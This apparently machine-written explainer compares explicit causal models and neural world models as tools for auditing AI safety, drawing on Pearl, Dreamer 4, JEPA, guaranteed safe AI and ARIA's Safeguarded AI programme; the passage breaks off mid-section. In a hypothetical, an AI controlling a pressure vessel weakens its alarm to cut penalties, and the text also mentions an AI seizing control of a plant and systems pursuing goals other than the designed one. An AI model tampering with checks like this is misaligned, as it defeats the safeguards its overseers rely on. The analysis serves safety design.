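# Causal and neural world models: which gives safety researchers causal structure they can read

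## What causal and neural world models are

A world model is the part of an AI system, or of a tool for checking one, that predicts how a situation will develop, including in response to actions. The two main kinds are explicit causal models and neural world models. An explicit causal model has separate variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. A neural world model is contained in a trained neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers it computes while running), and nobody specifies its variables or arrows in advance. Some safety researchers want explicit causal models because a person can inspect the variables and arrows. Others reply that a large causal model learned from data can be as hard to understand as a neural network, and that researchers can sometimes extract causal structure from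 networks.

Safety researchers need to know what a system predicts its actions will cause, because a wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look acceptable. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle it cannot currently see. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, its model may predict a clear path and its planner may choose that path. Planning also makes model errors worse, because small errors build up over a long imagined sequence and a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome can favour actions the model is too optimistic about. An auditor who could read the prediction and what it was based on might notice the missing obstacle before the robot moved.

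### Structural causal models

The standard mathematical form of an explicit causal model is the structural causal model. It computes each variable from its direct causes, known as its parents, and a noise term that stands for whatever the model leaves out:

$$X_i = f_i(\text{parents of } X_i,\ \text{noise}_i)$$

Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, illustrates it with five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. As equations:

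- season = noise₁
- rain = f₂(season, noise₂)
- sprinkler = f₃(season, noise₃)
- wet = f₄(rain, sprinkler, noise₄)
- slippery = f₅(wet, noise₅)

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones present. Leaving out an arrow from season to slippery amounts to claiming that the season affects slipperiness only through the other variables. Each equation also represents a separate mechanism, assumed to stay the same when someone changes another.

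A causal model's diagram contains less information than its equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not). The diagram has arrows from both to the flame but doesn't show that the two are multiplied. The model also leaves out oxygen, on the assumption that there is always enough. An arrow means "direct cause" only relative to the chosen variables. Adding a variable for the spark between igniter and flame would replace the one arrow with two.

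### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

In his Turing Award lecture, Pearl (2021) sorts questions about the pavement into three types: "What is?", "What if?" and "Why?". A numerical example shows how much the answers can differ. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) gives a version in which rain or the sprinkler wets the pavement with probability 0.9, and wet pavement is slippery with probability 0.8. The other figures here are invented for illustration. The season is dry or rainy with equal probability. Rain falls with probability 0.1 in the dry season and 0.6 in the rainy season, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.7 in the dry season and 0.1 in the rainy season.

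In the observational case, a passer-by sees that the sprinkler is off and wonders whether the pavement is slippery. The idle sprinkler is evidence that it is the rainy season, raising the probability of that season from 50% to 75% and the probability of rain from 35% to 47.5%. Multiplying 47.5% by 0.9 and 0.8 gives a 34% chance that the pavement is slippery.

Now suppose that somebody walks up and turns the sprinkler off. This is an intervention, written do(sprinkler = off). To represent it, one deletes the equation for the sprinkler, puts "sprinkler = off" in its place and leaves the other four equations alone. In the formula for the joint probability, the factor that linked the sprinkler to the season drops out:

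$$P(\text{season, rain, wet, slippery} \mid do(\text{off})) = P(\text{season})\,P(\text{rain}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{wet}\mid\text{rain, off})\,P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{wet})$$

Turning the sprinkler off gives no information about the time of year, so the probability of rain stays at 35% and the chance of slippery pavement is 25%. Anyone who used the observational 34% to predict the effect of turning it off would overestimate that chance by about a third.

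A counterfactual asks what would have happened on an occasion that has already gone some other way. Suppose the sprinkler was on and the pavement was slippery, and nobody checked for rain. Would the pavement have been slippery had the sprinkler been off? Pearl gives a procedure:

1. Use what happened to update the probabilities of the noise terms. A running sprinkler suggests the dry season, so the probability of rain falls to 16%. The slippery pavement shows that, on this occasion, water did wet the pavement and wetness did make it slippery.
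2. Delete the sprinkler's equation and set the sprinkler to off.
3. Compute the outcome with the updated noise. The pavement would now have been slippery only if it had rained, so the answer is 16%.

Unlike the answers to the other two questions, the counterfactual answer also depends on how the noise terms are set up. The calculation above used a single noise term to decide whether water wets the pavement, whatever the source. If a separate noise term instead governs each combination of rain and sprinkler, each still giving 0.9, every observational and interventional probability stays the same, but the counterfactual answer drops from 16% to under 15%. This is why Pearl says that counterfactuals require the functions themselves, and that the graph and its probabilities are not enough.

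### What makes a Bayes net causal

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables and arrows with a table of conditional probabilities at each variable. Mathematically, the arrows need not represent causes, although the net looks just like a causal diagram and people often read it as one. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives the example of an arrow from Fire to Smoke. One can reverse the arrow, work out the new tables with Bayes' rule and get a net that represents the same joint distribution. Putting out the fire stops the smoke, but clearing the smoke does not affect the fire, and one cannot learn this difference from the joint distribution alone.

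A causal Bayes net adds the requirement that arrows run from causes to effects. Choosing an arrow's direction then takes a different kind of judgement, and Pearl's test is to ask which variable responds to the other. Causal arrows make the net easier to revise when something changes. For example, one can represent a broken sprinkler by deleting the sprinkler's links, or a tent over the pavement by deleting the arrow from rain to wet pavement. If the arrows followed a non-causal order, either change would require much more elaborate rebuilding.

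An ordinary Bayes net yields the 34% but not the 25%. A causal Bayes net yields both. Of the three formalisms, only a structural causal model, with its functions written out, determines the counterfactual.

### Neural world models

Early AI programs also had handwritten world models. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (September 2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used a handwritten model to answer questions about blocks on a table. Handwritten models could not cope with more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Deep learning revived the idea, but now a network learns the model from data.

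Most neural world models share a basic form. An encoder turns the history of observations and actions into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. A predictor takes that state and a candidate action and outputs the next state, often with an expected reward. The internal state need not match the physical one, because training shapes it to summarize history in whatever way suits the system's predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. They see this problem as most severe in models such as MuZero, a game-playing system whose model keeps only the information its search for good moves requires.

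Dreamer is the best-known line of recurrent latent models. Its earlier versions encode each observation into a compact hidden ("latent") state and use a recurrent network to carry that state forward between steps. The network then generates imagined trajectories, and the agent improves its behaviour on them through reinforcement learning (training by reward).

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, a later model in this line that replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. One part compresses video frames, and a second predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recorded data, without playing the game during training. The task takes over 20,000 mouse and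 keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 used a hundredth as much data as VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, and learned most of what it knows from video with no record of the actions taken. It needs only a small amount of video with actions recorded.

Dreamer 4 includes a piece of causal structure that was designed by hand. The tokens that carry the agent's current task can attend to the model's other tokens, but the other tokens cannot attend to the task tokens. The task can therefore influence the predicted future only through the agent's actions. Hafner and colleagues call this crucial for avoiding causal confusion, since without it the model could learn to predict that diamonds will appear because the agent's task is to get them.

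**Joint-embedding predictors.** Yann LeCun argues that training a network to predict every detail of a video is a mistake, because most of the detail is unpredictable. He proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares it to the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and ignores the positions of the molecules. A JEPA trains an encoder and a predictor together, so that the encoder keeps as much of the input as it can while dropping what the predictor can't predict. The main hazard is collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same thing for every input and prediction becomes trivial. To plan with a JEPA, one specifies a target state and searches for actions whose predicted outcome is that state.

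Like a JEPA, Dreamer 4 predicts compressed representations rather than raw pixels, so the two approaches are closer than LeCun's criticism of generative models might suggest. They differ in how they learn what to keep, because only Dreamer 4 trains its compression to reconstruct the picture. A human inspector can therefore use Dreamer 4's decoder to turn its predicted futures into video, while a plain JEPA has no decoder. But Wang and colleagues warn that realistic-looking output can hide causal and physical errors, and Hafner and colleagues report that interactive video generators such as Genie 3 still have trouble simulating the precise physics of objects.

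In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) find that both kinds fall short in making causal structure explicit. Dreamer's learned states need not have any causal or semantic interpretation. LeJEPA, a recent joint-embedding method, has mathematical guarantees about what its representation recovers, but it does not by itself specify the causal variables, the mechanisms or where one could intervene.

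**Implicit models in language models.** Language models are trained to predict text, and it is an open question whether they also build an internal model of what the text describes. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah, all prominent AI researchers, believe that they do. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that the evidence pointed instead to "bags of heuristics", meaning many disconnected rules of thumb that work case by case. Its main example was a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. The directions were nearly perfect, but performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. A system with a consistent street map would have found a way around the blocked streets. This model was trained for a single narrow job, so the result does not settle what larger and newer general-purpose models contain.

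### Two things called "causal structure"

Writers on this subject use "causal structure" to mean either the causes and effects in the world that a model represents, such as rain wetting pavement, or the causal workings of the network itself, such as an activation in layer 5 affecting an activation in layer 6. Pearl makes a similar distinction when he describes a Bayes net as a model of the environment and classes neural networks with models of the reasoning process. The arrows in his sprinkler diagram represent causal relations in the weather and the plumbing. Separate software computes answers from the diagram, and its steps don't represent events in the world.

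It is easy to confuse how a neural network computes with what it represents about the world. Anyone who has the network's weights can see every connection, but they cannot tell from a list of a billion multiplications whether the network represents rain as a cause of anything. Researchers use two main tools to work out what a network represents from how it computes.

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity, such as whether the sprinkler is on, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new cases, the activations contain that information, although the network may not use it.

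An activation edit changes a network's internal values while it runs, so the researcher can see how the output changes. If pushing the activations towards "sprinkler off" lowers the predicted chance of wet pavement, the network was using those activations to make its prediction.

Even a successful edit only identifies a cause inside the network, which may not correspond to a cause in the world. For example, a network might use slippery pavement as evidence that it has rained. Shifting its activations towards "slippery" would raise its estimate of rain, even though slippery pavement does not cause rain and the network need not represent it as doing so. Attributing a causal model to a network therefore requires more than a successful edit. The usual candidate is causal abstraction, a systematic match between interventions on a simple causal model and interventions on the network.

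### Two kinds of interpretability

"Readable" also has two meanings. Structural interpretability is being able to see which parts of a model depend on which others, and how. Naming interpretability is knowing what each part represents in the world.

The sprinkler model has both causal structure and meaningful labels, but a model can have one without the other. If its variables were renamed V1 to V5, a reader could still see that V4 depends on V2 and V3, and could still compute the effect of setting V3, but couldn't tell whether V3 is a sprinkler or a reactor valve. Probes tend to provide labels without the structure. A researcher may find the sprinkler in a network's activations without knowing what the network computes it from or what it affects. Some critics hold that explicit causal models are readable mostly because of their labels.

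The parts of a learned model often have no names, even when the model's structure is sound. Kori and Russo describe a robot facing a red block and a blue block. Two models trained on its camera images might store the blocks in opposite slots yet make identical predictions and decisions. Nothing in the robot's experience determines which slot should hold the red block, so a person has to inspect the slots and label them.

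### A difference of degree

Both sides of this dispute use the word "causal". LeCun calls any learned predictor that takes an action as input a causal world model ("state, action, next state"). He contrasts it with an unconditional model, which only predicts how things will unfold if left alone. By this definition, Dreamer 4 and any JEPA that takes actions as input are causal world models.

Taking an action as input does not by itself make a prediction interventional. According to Kori and Russo, the actions in the training data must be random, or the model's state must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and its outcome. Every relevant action must also have some chance of occurring in each state. Otherwise the model learns only what tends to follow an action. Suppose a predictor is trained on a gardener's records, which list the sprinkler setting and the state of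 the pavement but omit the season and the rain. For the action "off", it would predict the passer-by's 34%, but turning the sprinkler off actually gives 25%. The predictor has the form of LeCun's causal model but gets the causal question wrong. Adding the season to the records removes the error. A system trained on recorded behaviour, as Dreamer 4 was, can make the same error wherever the person at the controls knew something that the recording does not show.

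LeCun's formula can be drawn as a graph with three nodes and arrows from state and action to next state. This graph is an explicit but very coarse causal model, because the "state" node may be a list of thousands of numbers whose dependence on one another is hidden inside the network. Other systems fall in between, such as the causal dynamics methods that Kori and Russo point to, which start from state variables that somebody has already specified and learn which of them affect which. A structural causal model can also be opaque, because its definition doesn't limit how complicated a function f_i may be, and f_i could be a neural network with a million weights. How much an auditor can read depends on how finely the variables divide up the situation and how much of the prediction is hidden inside the functions.

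## What an explicit causal model lets an auditor check

People who favour explicit causal models make four claims about models at the readable end of that range, which have few variables and simple functions. They say that the builder has to state the assumptions, that a reader can see which arrows are missing, that specialists can check each mechanism without understanding the rest, and that anyone can calculate what an intervention would do before somebody tries it. Any of these claims could hold without the others, so it helps to test each one on a small case.

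### A pressure vessel with an alarm

In a made-up example, a vessel in a chemical plant has high pressure on 10% of days. High pressure sets off an alarm 90% of the time, and the alarm also goes off on 5% of low-pressure days. The vessel ruptures on 20% of high-pressure days and 0.1% of low-pressure days. Nobody acts on the alarm. The causal diagram has two arrows, one from pressure to alarm and one from pressure to rupture.

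An inspector notices that the alarm is quiet today. Quiet days are mostly low-pressure days, so a rupture is unlikely:

$$P(\text{rupture}\mid\text{no alarm}) = \frac{0.1\times 0.1\times 0.2 + 0.9\times 0.95\times 0.001}{0.1\times 0.1 + 0.9\times 0.95} \approx 0.33\%$$

Now suppose that a technician, or an AI system running the plant, silences the alarm. This has no effect on the pressure, so the chance of a rupture is the same as on an average day:

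$$P(\text{rupture}\mid do(\text{no alarm})) = 0.1\times 0.2 + 0.9\times 0.001 = 2.09\%$$

A predictor fitted to the plant's logs learns that the vessel ruptures on 0.33% of the days when the alarm is silent and 13.4% of the days when it sounds. If an AI system uses this predictor to choose its actions, silencing the alarm appears to reduce the risk fortyfold, but the risk is 2.09% whether the alarm is silenced or not.

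*What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes the same gap in autonomous driving, where a model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without learning how the risk changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades.

A neural network can also give the right answer without a causal diagram. If the plant silenced the alarm on randomly chosen days and logged which days those were, the logs would show ruptures on 2.09% of the silenced days, and a network trained on the logs would predict correctly. The log has to distinguish a silenced alarm from a quiet one, though. If the plant silenced the alarm on a random half of all days and logged only "no alarm", the network would learn 1.27%, which answers neither question. The output is a percentage in every case, so an auditor would have to know how the plant collected its data to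 tell which question the percentage answers.

### What the auditor can dispute

The diagram has no arrow from alarm to rupture, so it assumes that nobody acts on the alarm. An auditor who knows the plant can dispute that assumption. Suppose operators respond to the alarm by opening a relief valve, which cuts the chance of rupture at high pressure from 20% to 2%. The vessel then ruptures on 0.47% of days with the alarm working and on 2.09% with it silenced. The rupture rate on days when the working alarm doesn't sound is still 0.33%, because nobody opens the valve on those days. A predictor would therefore learn the same 0.33% whether silencing the alarm does no harm or more than quadruples the risk of rupture.

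A missing variable is much harder to notice than a missing arrow, because an explicit model requires its builder to state how the chosen variables relate but not which variables were left out. For example, a power failure might both knock out the alarm and stop the pump that keeps the pressure down. If the builder never thought of power failures, the diagram has no node for them, and nothing in it prompts the auditor to ask about them.

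The model's numbers come in three tables, for the pressure, the alarm and the ruptures, which different people can check separately. An instrument engineer can bench-test the alarm without knowing anything about ruptures, and a metallurgist can check the rupture rates. If the plant buys a better alarm, which catches 99% of high-pressure days and goes off on 1% of the others, only the alarm's table changes. The chance of a rupture on a quiet day drops to 0.12%, which anyone can calculate on the day the alarm arrives. The log-fitted predictor would keep giving 0.33% until it had enough new data. This assumes that the mechanisms are separate. If fitting the new alarm meant drilling a hole in the vessel, the rupture table would have to change too.

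A wrong arrow makes the calculated effect wrong, and an auditor may not be able to detect the error from the logs. Suppose somebody drew the first arrow backwards, giving alarm → pressure → rupture. With suitable tables, the reversed diagram fits the logs exactly as well as the correct one, as in Pearl's example of fire and smoke. But in the reversed diagram silencing the alarm changes the pressure, and the calculated risk after silencing is 0.33%, the same wrong answer the log-fitted predictor gives. An auditor who missed the mistake would get this answer with a causal diagram that seems to support it. An engineer would spot this mistake immediately, because alarms do not pressurise vessels. In a model of a cell or a labour market the right direction can be far less obvious, and experiments are needed to find out whether readers catch such mistakes in practice.

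### Six levels of world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes an approach to AI safety that depends on having a world model people can trust. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model predicts the consequences of the AI's outputs. The safety specification defines mathematically which consequences are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, but the proof holds only relative to the world model. If the proof relies on a causal arrow that points the wrong way, it guarantees nothing about the actual plant.

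One reason to audit a separate world model, rather than the AI's own policy (the rule by which it picks actions), is that a readable world model might be easier to build than a readable and capable agent. Dalrymple and colleagues point out, for example, that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They say that whether a readable world model is easier to build is an empirical question, to be settled domain by domain.

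They sort world models into six levels:

| Level | World model | What somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | How the AI behaves in tests |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | Its predictions, where the outcome is known |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to models that people have already proposed, for example in the scientific literature |
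| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Every variable, arrow and probability |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | The proof, and the physics it starts from |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | The proof alone |

The order reflects how much safety each level would provide if it were built. At Level 0, a verifier can only prove things about the AI's inputs and outputs, because nothing connects an output to its consequences. A Level 1 simulator makes that connection, but many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, which Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a simulator built from physics may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, while a learned one depends on assumptions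 about its data and how well it generalizes.

At Level 2, the system guards against overconfidence by learning a probability distribution over causal models given the data. If plausible models disagree about an action, that is a warning. Comparing the result with published models is only a spot check, whereas at Level 3 experts have read the whole model. The pressure-vessel model would reach Level 3 once the plant's engineers had reviewed it. Level 4 replaces the experts' judgement with a proof that the simplified model accounts for everything the detailed physics allows. Level 5 makes no factual claims about the world that could be wrong.

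This ranking reflects benefit, not difficulty. Level 5 is out of reach for most of what people want from a safe system, because whether an action hurts somebody depends on facts about the world they live in. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to answer many questions. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which physical laws don't determine, so somebody has to infer it from data. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect a mixture of rigorous models of a system's own sensors and weaker models of its dealings with society.

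They place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, which is odd because their examples include epidemic simulators, which come with no proof connecting them to physics. By their own definitions, a carefully reviewed epidemic simulator belongs at Level 3. They doubt that hand-written models of users, economies and ecosystems can be accurate enough, and they suggest having language models write the causal models as programs. These programs could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

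### Reading an incentive off a diagram

An auditor can answer some safety questions from a causal model's arrows alone, without its numbers. A causal influence diagram is a causal diagram with two extra kinds of node. A decision node represents an agent's choice, and a utility node represents what the agent is trying to maximize. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses.

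An auditor can use these diagrams to check whether an agent could have a reason to tamper with something. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one cautious safety requirement, that an AI should have no incentive to influence the outside world. They cite, among other work, a 2021 analysis of agents' incentives by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which uses causal influence diagrams. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent can have a reason to influence a variable, as a means to its goal, only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility.

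Suppose an AI system controls the vessel's heating and can also adjust the alarm. The company penalizes it for every alarm because it takes alarms as a sign of danger. The diagram contains the path decision → alarm → utility, and the easiest way for the system to improve its score is to make the alarm less sensitive. If the company instead penalizes high readings on a separate pressure gauge, the system can still adjust the alarm, but no path leads from the alarm to the utility, so the system has no incentive to tamper with the alarm, whatever the probabilities are. A path now runs through the gauge to the utility, so the company should protect the gauge.

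A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and that incentive might be weak or even welcome. If operators respond to the alarm and the company penalizes ruptures, the system has a reason to influence the alarm, but it might do so by making the alarm more reliable. The absence of a path is more informative, provided that the diagram is right and the agent is pursuing the utility drawn in it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a trained system may not adopt the goal its designers specified, in which case a diagram of that goal is little help in predicting what the system will do.

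### Is the world too complicated?

A vessel with three variables is easy to model, but an AI system that trades, writes software and advises people affects markets and human decisions, and parts of that world are chaotic. A critic can argue that nobody could build an accurate enough model of that world, even in principle.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that the verifier has proved the AI safe for n steps according to the model. Then the AI is safe in the real world with probability at least

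$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The guarantee weakens as the model gets less reliable, as it should, but it weakens quickly. With one error in a thousand steps, it falls to 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps allows only about one error in 100,000 steps. The guarantee also requires knowing ε, and for a model of an economy it is hard to see where a trustworthy value would come from. Shorter deployments help, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching to a safe mode if nobody can verify it again. They also want monitors that compare the model with what happens and hand control to a backup system when the two diverge.

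Another of their replies is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is a good answer to the objection that accurate models can't exist, but it doesn't show that readable ones can, since the dangerous AI's model might be a neural network that nobody understands. The two models also have to cover different things. An AI that wants to seize control of a plant needs to predict whatever bears on its plan, while a safety model has to cover every effect that the specification mentions.

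Finally, they argue that the objection applies to every approach, because any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. For example, a million miles of driving without a test driver stepping in is evidence that an autonomous car rarely fails, but only if road conditions stay the same. If human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars, the evidence may no longer apply. They are right that testing has hidden assumptions too, but a developer choosing between methods will care about how strong the assumptions are as well as whether they are written down, and a detailed causal model of society needs a great many assumptions.

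### What readability costs

Dalrymple and colleagues concede more to the objection that a readable model will be less accurate. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, especially since such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They accept that in some domains, researchers may have to choose between the two.

They get around this with a nondeterministic model, which lists the ways a person might behave without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the AI meets the specification for every listed behaviour. In the pressure-vessel example, the list might run from an operator who always opens the relief valve to one who never does. The chance of rupture then lies somewhere between 0.47% and 2.09%, and any guarantee has to be based on 2.09%. If the specification requires less than 1%, the plant doesn't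 meet it, even if its real operators nearly always open the valve.

The model is still readable and contains nothing false, but its answer is now a range. The worst case gets worse as the list of possible behaviours grows. If the list included everything an operator is physically able to do, it would include sabotage, and the verifier could guarantee very little. Somebody has to decide which behaviours to leave off. That decision is the kind of assumption about people that nondeterminism was supposed to avoid, although an auditor can at least read the list.

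*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) shows a different drawback. The paper is about how to simulate a world for testing an AI agent with as few computing resources as possible. An agent knows its world only through its own actions and their outcomes, so many different world models produce exactly the same experience, and a tester can choose between them. Each model in the paper is a machine with a memory state that takes the agent's action at each step, produces an outcome and updates its state. A machine with fewer states needs fewer resources to simulate.

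Merging states that behave identically saves memory, but Rosas and colleagues show that it does not always produce the smallest possible model. To shrink the model further, they allow the "probabilities" of the states to be negative, as long as they still add up to one and the predicted outcomes are correct.

A toy example shows how this works. An agent can set two lamps to any combination of on and off. It can then look at one lamp, after which both go out. An ordinary model needs four states: both off, left on, right on and both on. But the agent never gets to see the two lamps together, and for any single look, "both on" gives the same prediction as

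$$\text{left on} + \text{right on} - \text{both off}$$

For the left lamp this is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the lamp is certain to be on, and the right lamp works the same way. A model with three states is therefore enough. But it assigns a probability of minus one to both lamps being off. Nobody can run such a model forward state by state, because a negative probability cannot be sampled from. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the most compact models are opaque, and that no single world model is best for every purpose. For instance, a tester who wants to trace a bad outcome to its origins may need a model that also runs backwards in time, which not every model can do.

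This trade-off is narrower than the one in the objection. The three-state and four-state models make identical predictions, so the readable model uses more memory but is just as accurate. The theorems also concern machines with hidden states and don't cover causal diagrams.

A model compressed from the agent's point of view may also drop a fact that matters for safety, which is the problem Wang and colleagues see in MuZero. If the agent gets no signal when the vessel ruptures, and nothing it later observes depends on the rupture, a minimal model can omit ruptures. To prevent this, the tester would have to add ruptures to the list of outcomes that the model must reproduce.

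### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the main public funder to have put this approach into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and will finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" system that verifies its outputs first.

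Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have funded machine-learning research. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills. He had thought he would probably reject every applicant. He has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs it.

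Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* sets out the new plan, dated May 2026. The £18 million meant for machine learning now pays for open-source tools that AI agents and people can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme has also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the call was meant to help demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, and that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing projects on physical systems will be completed. In one of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical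 models of the chains.

The current funding is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate red team will attack. The first round offered each building team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to *ARIA*, a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. The round now open closes on 31 October 2026, and Innovate UK Business Connect says applicants will hear on 30 November. An earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, is a good precedent. In that programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

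Software is also where the world model is easiest to write, because it consists mostly of the program's own rules and a list of what an attacker can do. Success there would be little evidence that anyone can audit a causal model of an economy. The auditor would also still have to read the specification and the assumptions underneath, because a proof is only as strong as they are, as Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes Dalrymple as doubting that the science needed to treat advanced AI as reliable will arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and as recommending efforts to control and limit the damage instead.

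Causal questions are still part of the programme's theory. Ammann wants specifications that can limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been if the AI had done nothing. For the pressure vessel, such a specification would compare silencing the alarm with leaving it alone. Silencing it adds no risk if nobody acts on the alarm and 1.62 percentage points if operators do, so the verdict depends on a single arrow in the causal model. She also lists epidemiology, climate and macroeconomics as later applications. The causal structure in these fields is itself uncertain, and she expects that verification there may only be able to show that a model is consistent, not that it is correct.

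## Whether people understand causal diagrams better than other models

The claim that causal models are easier to read is partly about readers, and researchers have tested it on several thousand people. The results depend on the task. Causal explanations have helped people predict an agent's next move, but causal diagrams have made people better at some everyday decisions and worse at others. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers can spot a wrong arrow in a causal diagram, and the closest experiments, which used a different kind of transparent model, had discouraging results.

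### Predicting what an agent will do

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explained the behaviour of an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent had learned by trial and error and had no causal model of its own, so the researchers drew one by hand. It had nine variables, such as the number of barracks and the number of enemy units destroyed, and its arrows were linked to the agent's four possible actions. The researchers then fitted the model's equations to records of the agent's play. A viewer could ask why the agent had built supply depots and not barracks. The program followed the arrows from each action to the agent's goals, compared the two routes, and answered that the agent needed more depots to destroy more of the enemy.

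The 120 participants, recruited online, were split evenly into four groups. One group only watched video of the game. Another watched the video and read which variable each action was likely to increase. The other two groups got causal explanations with the relevant part of the diagram, one group in a plain version and the other in a more detailed one. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

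| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Video only | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, plain | 10.90 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would score 8, so the first two groups had learned very little. Participants given the plain causal explanations scored about 2.4 points higher than those who saw only the video (p = 0.006), or roughly one more correct prediction in eight, and about 2 points higher than those given the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). Those given the detailed version did not score significantly higher than either of these two groups. Participants found the plain causal explanations more complete and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but not significantly easier to understand, and they didn't trust the agent significantly more.

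It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the causal form, because the causal explanations also told people what the agent was trying to achieve. The relevant-variable explanations left that out, and knowing the agent's goal might be enough to help people guess its next move.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, come closer to comparing a causal model with the usual tools for explaining neural networks. They learned causal diagrams from trained agents playing MicroRTS, a small strategy game, using variables that experts had chosen, such as the number of each side's barracks. Eight experienced strategy-game players then predicted what would happen next. They got 8 out of 8 answers right with a causal diagram and 4 out of 8 with SHAP values, which score how much each input contributed to a network's output.

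Zhang and colleagues present this only as suggestive, because eight people are too few for a statistical comparison. The comparison was also uneven, because participants with SHAP values could look back at earlier moments in the game and those with diagrams could not. Even among these experts, one was puzzled by a pair of negative arrows running both ways between two types of unit, until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off in what the agent produced.

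### Choosing what to change

Results for diagrams are more mixed when people have to choose an action themselves. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people to advise a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The options were a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding her friends and watching less television. The researchers counted diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight among the options. Of the people who got no extra information, 88.8% chose diet, compared with 80.1% of those who saw a causal diagram of what affects weight and 82.7% of those who read a text with the same content.

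Most of those lost answers went to the option of walking once a week, and most of the rest to avoiding friends. The diagram did show exercise as a cause of weight, but it specified more exercise than one walk a week. It also showed social life as an indirect cause. Some readers may therefore have followed an arrow that was in the diagram but matched it to a poor option.

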